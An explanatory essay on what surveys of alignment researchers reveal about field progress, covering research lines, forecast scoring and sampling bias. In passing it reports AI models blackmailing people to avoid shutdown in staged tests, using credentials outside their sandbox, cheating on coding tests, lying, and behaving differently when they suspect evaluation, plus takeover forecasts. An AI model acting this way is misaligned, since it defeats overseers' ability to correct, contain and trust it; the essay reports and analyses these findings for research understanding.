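# What surveys of alignment researchers can and cannot tell us about research progress

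## What is alignment research, and what would count as progress?

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Most of the work now concerns large language models, which underlie chatbots and the AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody has a direct measure of how well the field is doing, so several groups have run field-wide surveys of researchers whose main work is alignment. What an outsider can learn from their answers depends on what the respondents take "alignment" and "progress" to mean.

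People use the word "alignment" in different ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a narrower sense, in which a system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. In this sense, a more dependable product is a more aligned one. The paper also points out that people who use the word often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as which properties it should have.

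### The main lines of work

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer, and researchers try to work out which patterns in those numbers correspond to which concepts or plans. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, argues that this is useful because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but it is not clear that it would also get better at doing so without thinking about the test. But according to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), showing that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a shallow heuristic remains an open problem.

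Evaluations put a model in a situation and record what it does. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and others are interactive. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, describes an interactive one in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model being tested to behave badly. A separate judge model then grades the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but also the best alignment metric available. Researchers also build "model organisms", models with a deliberately planted flaw, to find out whether a given test detects the flaw or a given remedy fixes it.

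Developers use training methods to instil the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human feedback with feedback from an AI system that works from written principles. Targeted fixes can be very effective. In staged scenarios, many models from early 2025 would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic added some training data aimed at such misconduct, and Leike reports that the misconduct fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, and stayed there.

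Human feedback stops helping once people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses the case where a dishonest debater hides a flaw in an argument too complicated to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

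Theorists try to state the problem precisely enough to prove things about it. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) break a developer's intention into specific requirements and ask whether a system that satisfies the requirements used in training will also satisfy ones it has never encountered. They prove how much independent evaluation is needed for rigorous evidence of alignment across the requirements someone has written down. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture the intention, and when learning will carry over to new ones.

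### Three senses of progress

A researcher in any of these areas who says the field has made progress might mean that today's models behave better than last year's, that someone has solved a research problem, or that the field is better prepared for future systems. People worried about advanced AI mostly want to know about preparedness, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

In his January 2026 post, Leike judged each of these differently. He thought behaviour had improved a great deal, since the Claude models of September and November 2025 did much better in automated audits than those of May. Progress on solving problems was patchier. Anthropic had spent a good part of the year on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult to grade, such as judging a research idea. It had made little headway and did not really know why. On readiness, he said the field was still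 working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. Leike was nonetheless more optimistic than ever before, because he thought researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the job. The field looks closer to ready by that standard than it would if researchers had to align a superintelligence themselves.

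Solving a problem also doesn't automatically add to readiness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why. Nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers work on proxies such as model organisms and honesty tests. If they misjudge what a proxy result implies about alignment, the error can go unnoticed.

Behaviour can even improve while readiness declines. One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with gaps deliberately left in it, and counts how often the model uses credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic looked for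 the same suspicion in the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), quotes the finding that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

When a model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, a good score is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This matters because being ready for stronger systems includes being able to tell whether they are safe. Anthropic became less confident over the same months. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic kept the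 rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, despite that model's sandbox score.

Mythos 5.2's ability to detect tests does not show that it behaves well only for that reason. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing on how much awareness of tests changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic removed a dataset that was causing much of this awareness in an earlier model, Opus 4.5, and Leike reports that the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved.

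### How hard the problem might be

We can't say how ready the field is without knowing how much of the required work has been done, and nobody knows how much work is required. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made this point in 2023 with a chart of how difficult alignment might turn out to be. The scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (the open mathematical question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) to "impossible". People disagree about how likely each level of difficulty is.

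Hubinger used the chart in November 2025 to explain how someone could think current models "pretty well aligned" and still be very worried. If all that remains is to train away bad behaviour that people can detect, the problem is at the trivial or steam-engine end, and Hubinger expects the field to solve it. But Hubinger thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still quite possible, and there is little evidence to rule it out. People could still check models by reading their transcripts, and the misaligned behaviour found so far had been easy to spot because models tended to write out the bad reasoning in plain words. Developers had also done little training on long-running real-world tasks, such as managing a business for profit, which reward models for gathering money and influence. Hubinger considers this the most dangerous kind of training. Results up to that point would have looked much the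 same whether alignment was easy or hard, so success so far is little evidence of which it is.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because further speculative alignment work seemed pointless, disputes this. In reply to Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso argues that the field can fail many times and learn from each failure, and that each aligned model can help supervise a successor only slightly smarter than itself. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope. The worry is that the steps between models may grow as progress compounds, and that a misaligned model helping to design its successor could align the successor to itself. Both accept the same record of behaviour but disagree about whether the next step resembles the last one, which past successes cannot settle. The next steps are also arriving quickly. A year after Hubinger's essay, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and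 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credited the new model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, work that few people can check by reading it.

Estimates of progress in alignment depend heavily on the total work assumed to be required. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), a forum post, gives very rough estimates that its author had AI models produce. Safety work on steam engines between about 1700 and 1900 took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about three and a half million. Alignment has so far received between 3,600 and 27,000, with a middle value near 10,000. Using that middle value, the field has done between one third and two thirds of the work if alignment is as hard as steam-engine safety, but only 0.3% if it is as hard as Apollo. The author's own guess is 10–20%. One reader objected that a person-year produces more research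 today than it did in the nineteenth century, which is surely right, but the steam-engine and Apollo totals differ by a factor of more than a hundred. This arithmetic does not suit P versus NP, which the post estimates has received only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years. Solving it requires a new idea, and hiring more people might not produce one.

Alignment may also get harder as models advance, so the field could make progress every year and still fall behind. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Martin (2023) reworked Olah's scale to show which technique would be enough at each level. Human feedback would be enough at level 2, scalable oversight at level 4, oversight with advanced interpretability at level 6, and an entirely new kind of AI at level 9, while nothing would be enough at level 10. Martin placed the techniques then in use between levels 2 and 3 and thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's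 leading model at the time, plausibly needed about that much, while a successor might need level 5.

### Which answers can anyone check?

Survey questions about alignment research and its progress come in three kinds. The first kind asks for respondents' own views, such as which research direction they find most promising or how worried they are. An unrepresentative sample can make a view look more or less common than it is, but no outside fact can show that a sincere answer was mistaken.

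Other survey questions have respondents judge the present state of the field. These questions have right answers in principle, and the narrow ones can be checked in practice. For example, whether any frontier company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production is a matter of fact, even if only the companies can settle it. Whether the field is on track is harder to check, because that would require the missing denominator.

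Events can prove a forecast right or wrong only if the question is resolvable, meaning that a stated test will settle it by a stated date. Many of the best-known forecasts in the field don't meet this condition. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Nobody can score this estimate, because no one would be left to do so if extinction happened, and there is no deadline after which we could say that it hadn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", with no test for what would count.

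People can still revise such numbers in response to evidence. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%. By late 2025 he had sensibly lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models had shown no sign of such misalignment. But in a survey, an unresolvable probability still belongs with the reports of personal opinion, however it is phrased.

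### Scoring a forecast

When forecasts do resolve, the first thing to check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they rate as 80% likely will happen. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more.

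The same paper introduced what is now the standard measure of accuracy. In its usual modern form, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, the Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

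Suppose a researcher makes ten forecasts at 80% and seven come true. Each of the seven contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the three misses contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.28 + 1.92 = 2.20, which divided by ten gives a score of 0.22. If the researcher had said 70% each time, matching the actual frequency, the score would have been 0.21, so overconfidence added only 0.01. Nearly all of the score comes from giving the same probability to the events that happened and the ones that did not, which even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may do if they know very little about individual cases.

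Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and would give this researcher 0.44. Published scores are comparable only if they use the same version. Under either version, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, rather than a more cautious or dramatic one. If someone believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score in the modern form is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

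Ten forecasts is also a very small sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts at 80% will see seven or fewer come true about one time in three, so the record in the example is hardly evidence of overconfidence.

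## What have alignment researchers said about their field's progress?

Only one published survey of alignment researchers appears to have included a direct question about whether their field is on track. AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, ran it in early 2024. A 2021 survey covered risk, which bears on the question less directly, and some polls from July 2026 covered particular parts of the field. Most evidence of recent opinion on alignment as a whole comes from individual researchers' public statements.

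### Estimates of risk in 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (a large funder of the field), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) answered. The respondents included people who studied strategy and governance, not only alignment researchers, and none gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

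For both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended in the second. Bensinger told respondents to measure "enough" against an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human work, arrives.

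The mean answers to the two questions were about 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Answers to the first question ranged from 2% to 98%. Of the 43 people who gave a single figure for it, 16 said 10% or less and 11 said 50% or more. Answers to the second question also differed by employer, with the five MIRI respondents averaging 80% and the six from OpenAI about 21%.

The first question is the most relevant to progress, but a low answer doesn't mean that the respondent thought research was going well. The question concerns how much the world stands to lose because research falls short of what a huge effort could achieve. Someone who thought alignment was impossible should give a low answer, since no amount of research would help. A MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% gave the possibility that alignment is impossible as one reason for the gap between the two. Another respondent,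 who answered 20% and 90%, explained that technical research was necessary but that much else had to go right too.

Respondents did not claim much precision. One gave ranges, 10–50% for the first question and 10–90% for the second, because any single number felt unstable. Another, who answered 68% and 63%, wrote that a change of mood could move the figures by tens of percentage points. A third reported spending about three minutes on the question.

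Some people in the field also seem to adjust their estimates to suit their audience. One reader of Bensinger's results recalled giving unusually low probabilities to people who might find high ones off-putting, and noticing this afterwards. The same reader worried that answering another survey honestly would make the field look weird, but still entered 65% for things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%. Bensinger suspected that pessimists are generally less willing to give public estimates.

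That would explain why Bensinger's figures were higher than most public ones. But another reader pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower figures than Bensinger's. One of them, with 75 respondents, found a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its definition also covered deliberate misuse. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer in that survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. Without MIRI staff and those who named no employer, Bensinger's mean on the second question falls from 40% to 28%. That closes most of the gap between the means, but the median is still 26%, compared with 10% in the earlier survey. The questions differed too, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from shading.

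Bensinger could also check a 2017 forecast that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university groups would assign more than a 10% chance to an outcome close to the one in the first question. Of the 19 respondents from those groups who did technical or strategy research, 11 (58%) did so. Bensinger noted that opinion may have shifted in the intervening four years, but the forecast overestimated these colleagues' pessimism. AE Studio later found that alignment researchers made a similar mistake about one another's opinions.

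### The AE Studio survey of 2024

AE Studio posted its invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!* (2024), on 3 February on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. For each eligible respondent, the company offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation of that person's choice. Only alignment researchers with current grant funding were eligible, but when a reader asked who counted as an alignment researcher, the company encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to take part. About 125 people responded, and the company made 93 donations before ending the offer on 9 March, so roughly a quarter of respondents presumably answered too late or didn't qualify.

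The company published the results that May as *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, took a parallel survey. Most of the alignment respondents were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. About 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

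One reader quit the questionnaire partway through because it was long and they expected a poor sample. They guessed that the people who finished it were more junior and less involved than "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Those figures make it unlikely that most respondents were hobbyists, but many could still have been quite junior, since someone with a grant and eighteen months' experience would count towards both.

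Respondents rated the claim that current research was "on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". They also tended to disagree that current research covers the range of plausible approaches well. More than 60% agreed with "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", including majorities of both those who had published a paper (about 55%) and those who had not (about 75%). Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, or by early 2029.

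Respondents could also write comments, which AE Studio had a language model summarise. Some worried that the field was small, insular and too easily swayed by a few leading figures. Others said there was no objective way to measure how much a piece of research had achieved, which would make it hard for anyone, including the respondents, to know whether the field was on track.

AE Studio has an interest in how people read these results, because it works on what it calls "neglected approaches" to alignment and argued that doubts about being on track were a reason to pursue more of them. The company disclosed this interest and warned readers not to conclude from the survey that people should abandon theoretical work for interpretability. The finding on coverage supports the company's argument, but the on-track item alone does not, because respondents might have disagreed with the statement because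 they thought the field lacked time, money or staff. Support for a pause suggests that many respondents thought time was short.

### What researchers expected their peers to think

Respondents answered each statement twice, once for themselves ("I think X") and once for the community ("I think the community believes X"). AE Studio compared the two sets of answers.

| Topic | Respondents' own views | Their predictions of the community's views |
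|---|---|---|
| Most promising research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theoretical work last | About the same order |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | The community expects it |
| Alignment research and making AI more capable are mutually exclusive | Mostly disagreed | The community agrees |
| Alignment should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | The community is lukewarm |
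| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | The community is less hopeful |

AE Studio described the mistaken predictions as a kind of false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinion. But these respondents held one view and attributed a different one to their peers, which is usually called pluralistic ignorance. It can persist because people who believe they are in a minority may stay quiet. For example, researchers who think everyone else has lost hope might hide their own optimism.

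But the gap could also have arisen because the sample was unrepresentative. Respondents predicted the views of the whole community, and AE Studio checked those predictions against the views of the 125 people who answered. If those people were unusual, they could have judged the community correctly and still appeared to be wrong. For example, if staff at the leading AI companies expected AGI sooner and mostly skipped the survey, respondents who said that the community expected AGI within five years might have been right. The accurate predictions about research directions suggest that respondents knew the field reasonably well, but they don't rule out an unrepresentative sample as the explanation for the other topics.

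The answer format is also ambiguous. A respondent who somewhat agrees that "the community believes X" may mean that most people hold X weakly, or may be unsure what most people think. AE Studio suggested that a later survey could ask people to predict the distribution of answers, which would remove this ambiguity.

### Two headlines from one survey

AE Studio's survey of 125 alignment researchers can support the headline that they doubt their field will solve alignment in time, or the very different headline that they are more hopeful than they think their colleagues are. The write-up opens its list of results with the first finding and ends with the second, "on a positive note".

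These findings are compatible, because a researcher could easily expect significant progress without expecting a solution. The hopeful headline is also based on a comparison with how respondents thought their peers felt. If they thought their peers were very gloomy, they could be more optimistic than that without being very optimistic. AE Studio allowed for this by describing researchers as hopeful about making progress, or at least "explicitly not pessimistic".

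In its publicity, AE Studio has cited only the discouraging half of the results, and has changed the wording. In 2025 its alignment page said that the company had surveyed "top alignment researchers" and that fewer than a tenth of them thought today's methods "would actually solve the core problem before AGI". The page called this "a crisis". A March 2026 copy of the page, kept in Longterm Wiki's *AE Studio*, links the figure to the 2024 results.

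Fewer than one in ten of about 125 respondents is at most a dozen people. The write-up charted the answers to the on-track question without giving percentages in the text, but the company released the anonymised data with its *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can check the count. Even if the figure is right, the claim misdescribes the survey. The respondents were a mostly young group who had replied to an open invitation, and few readers would picture them as "top" researchers. They rated whether current research was on track, and someone could think the field is on track while doubting that today's methods are enough, because current research may produce better methods later. On a five-point scale, the people who did not agree also include those who chose the middle option.

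By November 2026 AE Studio had dropped the word "top" but moved the claim into the present tense. It now says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers "believe" this, and gives no date or sample size. AE Studio's two versions of the survey results also differ on another figure. In the forum post, AE Studio reported that respondents overestimated how much their community values high intelligence, by a factor of about 2.5 among effective altruists and by less among alignment researchers. The version on the company's own site, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), leaves out the effective altruists and gives the factor of 2.5 for alignment researchers.

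The survey records what respondents thought in February and March 2024, before much of the evidence that researchers now argue about existed. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained heavily with reinforcement learning on reasoning, that September. Developers had not yet seen models blackmail people in staged scenarios, or found that some extra training could stop it. Respondents may have become more or less hopeful since then, and describing their views in the present tense hides the fact that nobody knows.

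### The polls of July 2026

More recent polls come from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to be compassionate towards all beings that can feel, including animals. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) put 15 statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 July 2026. A panel of researchers had already answered 14 of the statements in private. The results name 14 panelists, though some versions of the announcement give the number as 15. Voters rated each statement from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), casting 1,444 votes in all.

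One statement was explicitly about progress, but only in a small part of the field. It was that "we are making good progress" on s-risks from AI, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and that this research is "on track". Only three of the 73 voters agreed, none of them strongly, and the average was −2.0. The panel also leaned towards disagreement. Some comments were about the difficulty of judging progress. One person blamed a "lack of clear feedback loops", and another thought the answer depended on how one defined good progress. We can learn very little about alignment as a whole from these votes, because someone could think that s-risk research was going badly and that most other alignment research was going well.

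Another statement predicted that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools of mechanistic interpretability, one of the field's main lines of work, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. CaML reports that 84% of forum voters agreed. The panel's responses averaged +0.4 but varied widely. One panellist expected an arms race. Another thought AIs could hide such behaviour only if developers trained hard against the tools or let a model train its successor, and that interpretability would keep working if developers took reasonable precautions.

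In AE Studio's survey, interpretability had been one of the two directions that researchers found most promising. The two results together don't show that the field has lost faith in it. The voters in 2026 were forum readers of any background, and CaML also advertised the polls on LessWrong and through the popular blog Astral Codex Ten. A tool can also be the most promising one available and still fail against a model that is trying to deceive it. The result doesn't mean that voters thought such evasion was 84% likely either, since CaML counted everyone above the neutral point as agreeing.

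The panel isn't a good guide to alignment researchers either. Howie Lempel commented that about five of its 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or possible AI sentience, and that at least two more focused particularly on suffering. CaML accepted the criticism. It also acknowledges that people read some of the terms differently, and that a vote in the middle of the scale could mean either a considered neutral view or that the voter didn't know. One reader, Vasco, told CaML that the right answer to a statement could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions.

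### Leike's optimism and Christiano's warning

Individual researchers have been much more explicit. Jan Leike's January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Leike had been optimistic for years but grew nervous in early 2025, when companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning and the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception in Anthropic's evaluations. Leike wrote a worried memo to colleagues, which he says "didn't age well". By the end of the year, Anthropic's audit scores had recovered, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's newest model. If someone who leads alignment research can change outlook this much in a year, a survey from early 2024 is a poor guide to current opinion.

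Leike's main reason for optimism was that simple fixes, like the one for blackmail, kept working while Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning. That is good evidence that developers can repair faults they can see. Leike thinks awareness of being tested explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models, but says he cannot speak for other companies' models. He also calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

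Leike's other reason is that AI systems are starting to do alignment research themselves. Over 2025, Claude took over writing nearly all of the code for his team's research and reading most of the transcripts. It also passed the interview the team uses to test job candidates' research ideas. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The question is useful because choosing a percentage takes more thought than ticking "somewhat agree". But the answers show only that the tools save work, not that the research they help produce is correct.

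One reader argued that this plan has a flaw that better models won't fix. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model, or a few similar models, do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle errors, and no independent group will notice them. The research also requires judgement at every stage, from how to organise code to which results look interesting, so people can't simply check the difficult parts. Leike's case depends on humans being able to follow what a human-level automated researcher does, but the reader's objection is that people may follow each step and still miss a mistake that runs through all of them.

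Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He expects much of this to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

Paul Christiano was much more alarmed in November 2026. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, pioneered the use of human feedback to train language models while leading alignment at OpenAI, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. He opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that neither an ordinary citizen nor the US president could stop them, just as a private person couldn't stop the US military.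 He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

These numbers combine a view about alignment with a view about how fast AI is advancing. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel a few days later, published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires a system of that kind, a 10% risk of takeover implies that such a system would escape human control about 30% of the time. This is a rough inference from figures he gave on separate occasions, but it shows how his estimate could double without any setback in alignment research, because he came to expect superintelligence sooner.

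Christiano's opinion of the research itself is easier to compare with Leike's, and they agree more than the headlines suggest. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (models finding ways to score well without doing the task) to help for the next few generations of models. Leike likewise thinks that developers can manage the faults of current systems. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Like Leike, he hopes that AI systems will solve the remaining problems.

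They differ most over whether there will be time. Leike expects a gradual transition, in which people improve their safeguards along with the models, although he warned that automated research might speed everything up. Christiano thinks the critical period could begin within months, and wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, leaving the companies unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

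Leike was assessing work by his own team and employer, and Christiano sits on the board of a company building these systems, although he was speaking as a private citizen. Their arguments can still be judged on their merits, but we can't tell how many alignment researchers agree with either of them. A survey of attendees at a summit on existential security in February 2026 asked about risk, the arrival of AGI and where to put resources, but nobody appears to have asked alignment researchers again whether their field is on track.

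## Who gets asked, and who answers?

A survey can misrepresent a field if the organisers leave part of the field off the sampling frame, which is the list of people from which they draw respondents. It can also do so if the people who don't reply think differently from those who do, which is called non-response bias. How well an outsider can check for either problem depends mostly on how the organisers recruited respondents.

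### Four ways of recruiting

The most systematic method is to invite every author at named conferences. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, does this for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the list came from five conferences and a journal, all leading venues for AI research. Anyone can look up who published there, so critics can say exactly who is missing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. A higher response rate would not fix that, because AI Impacts never invited people who publish only at those conferences.

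The results describe people who publish at the six venues, and few of them are alignment researchers. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and many of those presumably work on something else. An alignment researcher who publishes only on forums or a company's website would not be on the list.

There is no register of alignment researchers, so organisers who want to survey them often draw up their own list of invitees, as Rob Bensinger did in 2021. Because he knew whom he had invited, he could report a response rate (38%) and see that no respondent had named DeepMind as their employer. But the answers describe only the kind of people he thought to include. A short list can also be heavily weighted towards particular interests, as CaML's 2026 panel was towards animal welfare and AI sentience.

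Other organisers poll the people at an event, as happened at the summit on existential security in February 2026. They know how many people came, so they can calculate a response rate, which may be high because everyone is in one place. The guest list is the sampling frame. One reader of the summit results complained that the organisers had invited people partly for ideas they already shared, and had given them memos arguing for those ideas before the poll. If so, the poll records what a selected group thought after some persuasion. Even without the memos, people who have spent a day or two listening to one another may answer differently than they would have at home.

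The easiest method is to post an open link, as AE Studio did in 2024. Nobody knows how many eligible people saw the link, so nobody can calculate a response rate, and the results describe only the people who noticed it and had the time and interest to reply.

An open link can still be the right choice when a survey is meant to collect arguments. In October 2026 the mathematician Mark Hagen posted an open questionnaire for colleagues trying to make sense of AI's effect on their subject. Hagen (2026) warns in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* that it "isn't intended as a rigorous survey, and definitely won't be". Respondents answer in their own words, and everyone can read the answers. Some questions ask about the respondent's position in the profession and the economy, which may affect their views. Hagen wanted people to learn what others think and why. Self-selection hardly matters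 for that purpose, because a good argument is useful whoever wrote it, but it would matter a great deal if someone counted the answers and reported that 70% of mathematicians were worried.

### What the missing answers could change

Suppose that 15% of the people invited to a survey reply, and half of those who reply hold some view. Out of every 100 people invited, 15 answered and 7.5 of them hold the view. If none of the other 85 holds it, the true share is 7.5%. If all of them do, it is 92.5%. In general, if r is the response rate and s is the share of respondents who hold the view:

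lowest possible true share = r × s

highest possible true share = r × s + (1 − r)

If the response rate is r, the gap between the lowest and highest possible shares is always 1 − r, whatever the respondents said. At a 15% response rate, it is 85 percentage points. The gap is a little narrower for Bensinger's survey. Eleven of the 43 people who gave a single figure for his first question put the risk at 50% or more. Among all 117 people invited, the share who would have done so could be anywhere from 9% to 73%.

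The usual margin of error doesn't cover any of this, because it accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. For 2,778 respondents, it is about two percentage points either way. If AI Impacts had invited ten times as many people and again heard from 15% of them, the margin of error would have shrunk to well under one point, but the 85-point gap would have stayed the same.

The extremes are unlikely, since they require all nonrespondents to hold the same view. More realistically, people who hold a view may be somewhat keener to reply than people who don't. For example, a survey might invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are worried about a particular issue. If 24% of the worried researchers and 12% of the others reply, the organisers get 60 worried answers and 90 unworried ones. The response rate is 15%, and 40% of respondents are worried, compared with 25% of those invited.

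The general formula for this correction is:

true share = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

Here k is how many times as likely people who hold the view are to reply as people who don't. The table applies this to some published results. The first two rows use a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which between 38% and 51% of published AI researchers, depending on how they were asked, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. AE Studio found that more than 60% of its respondents favoured pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and the third row rounds this down to 60%.

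| Result | Share of respondents | True share if k = 1.5 | True share if k = 2 | True share if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, lowest figure | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| The same, highest figure | 51% | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Favour a pause or dramatic slowdown (AE Studio) | 60% | 50% | 43% | 33% |

The bias can also run the other way. If worried researchers were half as likely to reply as others, perhaps because the most worried were also the busiest, a survey in which 40% of respondents were worried would imply a true share of 57%.

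The response rate does not appear in this formula. If the decision to reply is unrelated to opinion, a survey with a 15% response rate gives an unbiased picture of everyone on its list. A high rate helps because it limits how large k can be. If 80% of people reply and half of the whole group hold a view, the holders can be at most 1.67 times as likely to reply as the rest, because even if every holder replies, 60% of the rest must have replied too. At 15%, k has no upper limit, so the organisers need other evidence about the people who did not reply.

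### How AI Impacts tried to limit the bias

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has more evidence on record about who was asked and who answered than any other survey in this area. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and she answers its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A copy of the *FAQ* from June 2026 still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The journal article by Grace and colleagues, published in October 2025, covers 2022 and 2023, so the details here are from the 2023 wave.

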